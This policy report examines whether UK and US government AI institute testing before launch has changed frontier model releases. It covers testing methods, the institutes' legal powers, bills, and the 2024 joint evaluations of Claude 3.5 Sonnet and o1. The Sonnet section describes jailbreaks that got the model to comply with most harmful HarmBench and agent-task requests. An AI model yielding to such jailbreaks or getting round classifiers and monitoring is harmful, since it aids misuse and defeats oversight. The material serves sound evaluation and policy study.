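# Whether government AI safety institute testing before launch has changed what AI developers release

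## The institutes, their tests, and what counts as an effect on a release

Since 2024 the British and American governments have tested some frontier AI models before their public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude, and are built by a handful of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was called for most of this period, does it in the United States. Both date from November 2023, when each was called the AI Safety Institute. They test by agreement with the developers, who generally decide for themselves what to launch. Whether the tests have changed any launch is therefore an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a test and as a change.

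### The two institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible ministry had one AI researcher when he arrived as chair in June 2023, and that he had more than 30 within a year. The prime minister announced the permanent institute on 26 October, according to technology secretary Donelan's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The government launched it a week later at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

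*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives two reasons for creating the institute. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some dangers also bear on national security, and only a government has the sensitive knowledge to test for those. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It would not regulate or be responsible for release decisions, and its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests.

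So the founders wanted the institute mainly to inform the government. Helping developers later became a second aim, and by September 2025 the institute named both in the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A test that doesn't change a launch may still have succeeded by informing the government.

The United States created its institute in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and told it to support President Biden's new executive order on AI, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and they published two joint reports late that year.

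Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, by then the British technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also added a team on criminal misuse and took bias and freedom of speech off the agenda. The institute had worked on bias a year earlier, when AI Safety Institute (2024) showed that a model advised a teenager with affluent parents to become a diplomat 93% of the time, and an otherwise identical teenager with less affluent parents 13% of the time. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and for testing before launch this seems about right. Chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks and the strength of safeguards were on the institute's list both before and after the renaming. Ten days after the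 announcement, a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, still told MPs to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The American change, in June 2025, came with harsher language. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and renamed the institute CAISI. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. The new task list partly supports both readings. CAISI was to look for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation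 of American technology, but also to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. MacKenzie's reading has held up better on testing, the task that bears on launches. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

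By mid-October 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Garance Burke reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and had no permanent head.

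### How a test proceeds

Testers start work before they have the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, is the fullest public description of the procedure. It describes how staff write and review their experiments in advance, and even draft the report and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, because the launch is often too close to leave time for this later. Each company and each exercise gets a code name.

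The institute says a good test needs access to both the version of the model that the developer means to release and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers want the second version because a model's refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show whether it could have answered. They also ask for a way to turn the outer safeguards on and off, permission to train the model a little further on their own examples, and conversations with the engineers who know it best. A developer may grant less. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example of generous access. The company gave both institutes models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with design documents and the live scores of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests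 and answers and block the harmful ones.

Once the testers have access, they can measure capability, meaning what the model is able to do. The cheapest method is a long set of questions in subjects such as microbiology or chemistry. A second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that human experts wrote. The testers can also set agent tasks, in which they connect the model to software tools and let it work through many steps without help. These are often "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. In expert red teaming, specialists question the model in person, sometimes for days. Uplift studies are the slowest method. They compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

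A score on any of these tests means little alone, so the testers compare it with the scores of human experts or earlier models. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers didn't find the prompts and tools that would bring out what it can do. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure a model's full capabilities. I would therefore read a capability result as the minimum a model can do.

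The institute sorts these methods into tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If the results are worrying, staff examine the model more closely by hand, which takes another week or two, and then move to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. In 2024 the institute called this scheme its "ideal end state", so it was more a goal than regular practice.

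In a safeguard test, the testers act as malicious users and try to get forbidden help from the protected version of a model. The safeguards are the model's trained refusals, the classifiers, and the monitoring that lets a company ban suspicious accounts. A prompt that gets past all of these is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. The useful result is usually how much skill and effort it took to break the safeguards. In its early work, the AI Safety Institute found that basic prompting broke some models' safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

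The distinction matters because developers respond differently to the two kinds of finding. A capability comes from training, and engineers can't delete it from any single place in the model. Retraining is slow, and the skill that helps attackers find flaws in a network also helps defenders fix them. So a developer who learns that a model is more dangerous than expected will mostly leave the model as it is and strengthen its protections, release it to fewer users or delay the release. A safeguard finding is a specific attack that works. Engineers can reproduce it, retrain a classifier or correct a setting, and ask the testers to try again, all without changing the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Some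 repairs are more extensive, and Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak. If government testing has changed releases at all, the evidence is most likely to be found in changes to safeguards.

After testing, the testers report privately to the developer, before launch if time allows. The public may see a version of the results, or nothing. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung counted 16 models that the British institute had evaluated by November 2024, some of them already public, and explained that results often contain sensitive material. They also stressed that the tests are not "government safety certificates". The first report on a named model's pre-deployment test in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's dated list of its publications, appeared six days after *Our First Year*.

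### What a test could change

A test could make a difference to a release in five ways:

- Whether the model comes out. The developer shelves it, or a government stops it.
- When it comes out. To show a delay one needs evidence of the earlier plan, and companies seldom publish their launch dates in advance.
- Who can use it. The developer may begin with selected customers and widen access later, or keep some abilities for vetted users.
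- What safeguards surround it.
- The model itself. The developer trains it further, or ships a different checkpoint, that is, another saved version from its development.

One finding can have several of these effects at once. For example, a company that postpones a launch may well use the extra weeks to work on its classifiers.

Adding a paragraph about a government test to the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and tests at launch, does not count as an effect on the release. Such disclosure is useful to researchers and customers, but it does not change the model, who can use it, when it launches or what protections it has.

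A test can be credited with one of the five changes only if the finding came before the change, the product did change, and some record connects the two. The timing is easy to get wrong. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its team later attacked the released system, so the one-day repair improved a product that people were already using and did not change the launch. The best records come from both the government and the developer. NIST has described the blog posts of OpenAI and Anthropic as accounts of security improvements "made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", which is stronger evidence than a company's word alone, though both parties have an interest in showing that the cooperation works.

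This standard will miss some real effects. A developer that expects government testing may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, leaving the testers no problem to find. The AI Security Institute lists "incentivising best efforts at improving safety" among the uses of independent evaluation. The claim is plausible, but an outsider cannot distinguish such preparation from what the developer would have done anyway.

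Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 20 March and gives government testers access on 1 March. On 8 March they report a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question about pathogens. The company retrains its classifier, the attack fails when the testers try it again on 15 March, and the model launches on 20 March. The system card provides the three facts the standard requires by describing the weakness, dating the report and naming the institute whose staff found it. The test counts as having changed the safeguards, but not the launch date, the customers or the model, which stayed as planned.

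A second invented company has told its customers to expect a general launch in June. In May, government testers privately tell the company that the model can complete a simulated network intrusion that no earlier model could finish. In June, the company opens the model to only forty security firms. In its system card, it attributes the restriction to "our evaluations" and mentions several pages later that a government institute also tested the model. The release changed after the finding, but nothing here shows that the finding caused the change. The company's own staff may have seen the same result in April, or the company may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The government test may still have been decisive, and one dated sentence from the company or the institute would be enough to establish that.

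## What power the institutes have over a launch

Neither institute can block or delay a model's launch. The British government set up its institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an act of Parliament, and ministers said in its founding paper that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes standards and does not license products, and the Commerce Department has told the centre to work through voluntary agreements. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, or can hand it over and launch it even if it dislikes the test results.

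The institutes' power lies in informing people. Testers can describe a flaw to the developer and offer to check the repair, and most of their influence must come from this. They can warn ministers or the security agencies, some of whom do have legal powers. They can also publish their findings, but an institute that published a critical report against a developer's wishes would probably lose access to that developer's next model.

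### From promises to agreements

Access began as a set of promises. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. A month later seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. At the Bletchley summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed in general terms to work together on testing new models before and after launch. None of these promises was a contract, and they did not specify how long before a launch access should start or how much of a model the testers should see.

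Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before launch, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Nick Clegg of Meta objected that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before launch a nice idea that was very hard to carry out. The developers' promises were worded so loosely that it is hard to show anyone broke them. The loose wording was also a problem for testers, who needed a particular model by a particular week.

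The American institute got firmer commitments in August 2024, when it signed written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to wording quoted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The briefing notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers. The quoted phrase also sets no minimum time for testing before launch, so a company that gave the testers access one day before would have satisfied it.

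In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, which brought the number of developers to five. CAISI announced at the same time that the earlier partnerships had new terms, which reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement describes fairly deep access:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, and can go on assessing them after launch.
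- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.
- The tests can take place in classified environments.

Classified testing matters because some of the best test material is secret. An official who knows how a real weapon works, or which flaws in a real network are still unfixed, cannot put that knowledge into a company's ordinary systems. The drawback is that the results are likely to stay secret too.

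CAISI lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, so it hopes to change products but leaves the decision to the company. The announcement includes no minimum testing period and no duty to act on a finding.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a month after those agreements. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives. PBS reported him saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model, compared with the 90 days that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported for the unsigned draft.

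The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns only cyber capability. It gave three departments 60 days to act: the Treasury; the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They were to create a classified set of tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the Director of NSA decides which models exceed that score, in consultation with other officials.

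Developers can then choose to ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. They can also choose to give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it goes to "other trusted partners", and to work with the government to select those partners, who would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, tend to describe the 30 days correctly as a preview before public release, but omit that the period comes before the model goes to the partners. The public launch may be some weeks after that. A government tester could therefore have a finding while only a few selected organisations are using the model, when a change would be cheaper for the developer. However, the period is "up to" 30 days, with no minimum.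 Even the full 30 days would be tight for a thorough examination, since the British institute estimates that the first two tiers of tests can take nearly that long, before full red teaming begins.

The third option, on choosing partners, is the most likely to affect a release directly. It gives officials a say in who uses the model first, but only if the developer invites them to take part. A change in who gets first use is one of the five kinds of change that a test could bring about.

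Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as "voluntary in form". The order does not give CAISI a named role, but the three departments must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI was already testing models before deployment and had signed up three more developers in May, so it is hard to accept Ropes & Gray's description of the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order instead gave the security agencies the lead on cyber tests.

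Lawyers who advise developers still took the order seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days. If companies follow this advice, the order could move launch dates even if no one finds a fault in any model. Outsiders would find this nearly impossible to detect, because a company that schedules a month for review has no delay to announce.

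The agencies met their deadline in August. A White House official said that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the measures used in the tests were also secret. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework.

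Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But the rules of the procedure are also secret, and these reasons don't apply to them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned in June that classification could let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) added that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on either. It also noted that nobody has published criteria for a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Until something like this happens, an outsider cannot tell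 whether a given model went through the procedure, let alone whether the procedure changed it.

### Who can stop a model

Other public bodies do have power over a release.

| Body | How it gets to see a model | What it can do about a launch |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer agrees | Advise the developer and ministers |
| CAISI (later CAISSI) | The developer agrees, in a written agreement with each of five companies | Advise the developer and other agencies |
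| NSA, under the June 2026 order | The developer offers access, for up to 30 days | Decide whether the model is "covered"; help to choose early users if the developer wishes |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | It has no testing power of its own under these rules | Require a licence before the model, or technology behind it, reaches foreign users |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | It can demand access for an evaluation | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

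Export controls are the Commerce Department's rules on which goods, software and technology may leave the country. Congress wrote them with weapons and sensitive equipment in mind. The department can require a single company to get a licence for a particular item, and sharing some technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. A commercial AI model usually has foreign users from its first day, and its developer usually has foreign engineers. A licence requirement can therefore badly disrupt a launch even though it does not cover sales to Americans. The department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service mentions the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model as an alternative to the order's voluntary approach.

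CAISI is part of the same department. Its testers cannot hold back a model, but their findings can reach a secretary who can. This makes the American centre stronger in practice than its legal status suggests, and stronger than the British institute, whose ministers have not used any comparable power on a model. It also makes the centre's independence more important. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the added prominence and money would affect launches only if the findings arrived unaltered.

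The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model (one suited to many different tasks) and demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026. A developer does not need the Commission's evaluation or approval before launching in Europe.

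The two institutes often get access to a model before the public does, but they cannot stop its launch. The Commerce Department and the Commission can stop a launch, or do something close to that, but neither has a general right to examine every model beforehand.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would change the American institute's position. The most advanced would give CAISI a basis in law, so that a future secretary could not simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text authorised $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that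 nobody could yet say exactly how much money the centre needed. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that by late November the figure in the legislation had risen to $100 million a year, for 2027 to 2029, and that House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January. Neither report mentions any power to hold back a model. More money and a basis in law would let the centre test more models, and more thoroughly, but its findings would still be only advice.

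Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with members of both parties. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The assessors would mostly be private. Amuse on X's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the Commerce Department would license verification companies, and that only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one for continuous assessment. The bill includes emergency restrictions for an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier by pressing companies to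 close known gaps.

Only one of these proposals, the American AI Security Act, would give government testers something close to a veto. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launching. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Because the bill gives the review to the NSA, the institutes would gain no power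 directly.

None of this was close to certain at the start of December. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was already reworking the bill and might proceed without him.

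Meanwhile, the administration was moving further towards self-policing. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. On 3 December the White House announced dates for meeting the commitments. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones in that report concerns government testing. In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies also hire their own evaluators. Gottheimer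 argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it, which seems right for classified work but less obviously right for the rest.

### For and against voluntary testing

Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that companies have already given government testers models without safeguards, design documents and the live scores of their classifiers. A law could require all of these, but its drafters would have to know in advance what to ask for, and what is useful changes as models do. The 2024 agreements already had new terms by the spring of 2026, while Congress has taken longer than that to decide whether to establish CAISI in law.

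Developers may also be more candid with testers who have no power over a launch. An engineer who suspects that a classifier has a weak spot can tell such a tester, and the two can look at it together. If the tester could postpone the launch by two months, the company's lawyers would want to be in the room, and they might advise the engineer to answer only the questions asked. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction. No government has had a compulsory system for frontier models long enough to compare it with voluntary testing, and the Commission's powers date only from August.

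One reason to doubt the institutes' power over a launch is that the developer chooses the date, and so decides how long the tests can last. A developer may also stay out of testing. Meta signed the September Accord but was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the June order could fail: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger. A company under pressure from a competitor has reason to stay out, seek a narrower definition, or shorten the review. That pressure will be greatest when a model is unusually capable, which is when a careful test would be most useful.

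When an institute finds a problem, the developer will usually fix it if the fix is inexpensive and spares the company embarrassment, whatever the law says. Delaying a launch by several months or withholding a profitable feature from most customers is against the developer's interest, and the institute can only recommend it. Voluntary testing is therefore likely to lead to many small changes to safeguards but few changes to release dates or to who gets access, even if the testers are excellent.

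These two arguments are partly compatible, because the first is mostly about how much testers learn and the second is about what follows from it. A law could set a minimum, such as 30 days with every covered model, and leave deeper cooperation to voluntary agreement. Gottheimer's bill comes close to this, and its deadline for the government addresses the common worry that a slow agency would delay a finished product for months. The bill's main weakness is that it requires developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations, which is the provision most likely to make them guarded. A law that required access but let developers decide how to respond would discourage candour less, but it would not make them act on the findings that are most expensive to address.

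The system has been less voluntary since June 2026. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor to suspend a model knows what officials can do if cooperation fails, and may accept a request it would have refused in 2024. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. The threat may well give testers more time and make developers more willing to listen to them, but it may also make developers more careful about what they show to a centre in the same department as the officials who enforce export controls.

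## The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, compared with what shipped

UK AISI and US AISI published their first joint reports on named models in late 2024. One covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the other covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes gave both developers their findings before launch and described their tests in enough detail for outsiders to compare the results with the products. When the companies wrote about these tests at launch, neither said that the tests had changed the release date, access, safeguards or model.

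### The first Sonnet, June 2024

UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it on 20 June 2024. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the British testers had finished their work and passed the results to US AISI. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so far given the British institute any models. He expected the institute to publish part of its results at some point, but it had not done so by the time the upgraded Sonnet came out in October.

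The only improvement that Anthropic's post attributed to a named outsider came from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, whose feedback Anthropic used to update its classifiers and train its models further. Anthropic also wrote that it had worked with outside experts "to test and refine the safety mechanisms" of the model, and it named UK AISI in the next sentence, which could suggest that UK AISI helped to refine the safeguards. File Hippo's news article *Anthropic delivers Claude 3.5 model* (2024) conflated the two organisations' roles, reporting that Anthropic had used feedback from both to fine-tune the model.

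The sentence about Thorn names the outside group and the change, so it is the kind of record that would establish an effect on a release. Anthropic wrote nothing similar about UK AISI. In a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman suspected that UK AISI had only shallow access to the model, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. If so, the testers may have had little to report.

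### What the institutes tested that autumn

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results of tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. The institutes tested o1 in the same three areas but did not test its safeguards, as their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings.

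The institutes compared both models with ones the public could already use. They tested the upgraded Sonnet against the original Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the list.

In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. PhD-level biologists had already answered the questions, which provided a human score for comparison. US AISI used five of the eight parts, totaling 1,166 questions. More than half are about reading and altering DNA and protein sequences, and the rest cover cloning procedures, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. On the sequence and cloning questions, the testers let the models write and run programs with standard biology software, because the human experts had also had tools.

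With those tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and did significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. On the same questions, o1 matched the experts only on tables. When US AISI asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 also matched the experts on cloning.

For the o1 exercise, US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had partly relied on ruling out wrong options. Some of o1's errors were tiny, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models.

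For the hacking tests, US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and its main score is the share it solved at least once.

UK AISI used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private. Private challenges are valuable because a model's training data may include the public ones and their solutions. Expert reviewers graded difficulty by the skill a person would need to solve each challenge. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who is new to security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years in the profession. The set had only a few challenges above apprentice level and none at the level of a state's hackers, so it could not have shown the limits of a very capable model's abilities.

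The testers also helped the upgraded Sonnet with a few tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. On one task, it regularly found two of the three flaws in the target system, but it could not exploit the decisive cryptographic flaw even with hints.

For software and AI development, US AISI set nine machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% equals the best human result. UK AISI used tasks that would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours. They included repairing servers, debugging a training run and answering questions that require web research.

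### The capability scores

The table gives the main scores, with the best score from an older model in brackets. The ± figures are standard errors, included where the institutes printed them, and indicate how much a score might change if the tasks were different.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet (best older model) | o1 (best older model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% ± 8 (35% ± 7.6) |
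| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Machine-learning problems | US AISI | 57% ± 7 (46% ± 5) | 48% ± 4 (49% ± 7) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine-learning tasks | UK AISI | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Most of the differences are small. The upgraded Sonnet solved one fewer Cybench challenge than the best older model, a gap of 2.5 points. Its lead of 11 points on US AISI's machine-learning problems is not statistically significant, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI.

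The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with models that were already public. The main exception was its result on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the records of its attempts.

The same model could also score differently from one report to the next. The upgraded Sonnet got 57% on the machine-learning problems in November but 49% in December, after US AISI had changed the limits on each attempt. On UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, its score rose from 36% to 46%. That may reflect only one more solved task, since the percentages would match five tasks out of 14 the first time and six out of 13 the second.

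The reports also contain a few slips. The Sonnet report's summary lists the best older model's score on the machine-learning problems as 48%, but its detailed table lists 46%. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists o1's apprentice-level hacking score as both 46% and 36%. The table above uses the lower figure, which also appears in the public summary. These slips seem no worse than one would expect from rushed tests, but a developer could hardly base a launch decision on differences of this size.

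### The safeguards of the upgraded Sonnet

The safeguard results were much clearer. US AISI took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, in three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. An AI grader, which US AISI staff had adjusted to match their own judgements on 50 examples, scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally detailed help).

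Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. The testers then tried four jailbreaks. Three were public, two of them slightly modified, and UK AISI had developed the fourth privately from a public technique. With each jailbreak, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5.

UK AISI reached the same result in its own tests. It added a private set of requests for help with crimes, which it wrote in consultation with the Home Office, and a set of harmful tasks for the model to carry out as an agent. Its main jailbreak got the model to comply with 78% of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. The jailbreak did not make the model less able, since it still answered about 60% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. A simpler attack raised the model's compliance with the harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would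 not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

UK AISI had not tuned any of its attacks to the new model. It had developed its main jailbreak against the original Sonnet, which had complied with 99% of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt. So the institute already knew of a weakness in the older model, and the version it tested that autumn still had it.

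The institutes do not disclose when UK AISI developed this jailbreak or whether it had told Anthropic. If Anthropic knew about it by the summer, the company either did not try to fix it or tried and failed. If Anthropic did not know, it had nothing to act on until the autumn test. UK AISI warned that an attack usually works best on the model it was designed for, so the fall from 99% to 78% may not be a partial repair. The new model was more vulnerable to one of two other public attacks and less vulnerable to the other.

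These tests had limits too. The institutes examined only the safeguards built into the system, and they noted that a company has other ways to prevent misuse. The institutes mostly measured whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, and did not have specialists check whether the instructions would work.

### What the institutes declined to judge

Early in both reports, the institutes tell readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". They describe the findings as a preliminary and partial assessment of the model at one point in time, and warn that an updated version might behave differently. They also say that their comparisons should not be used to choose between products. For the upgraded Sonnet, they add that the safeguard results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks".

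The institutes qualified their findings more heavily in the o1 report because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, given time constraints and other limitations of the exercise.

The institutes made no public recommendations to either developer. Each part of the reports ends by suggesting improvements, but only to the institutes' own tests. This fits UK AISI's founding policy that its tests are not pass/fail. The institutes had set no score at which they would advise a delay, so the reports state no consequence for even the worst safeguard result. The institutes may have been more direct in private.

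### The launches

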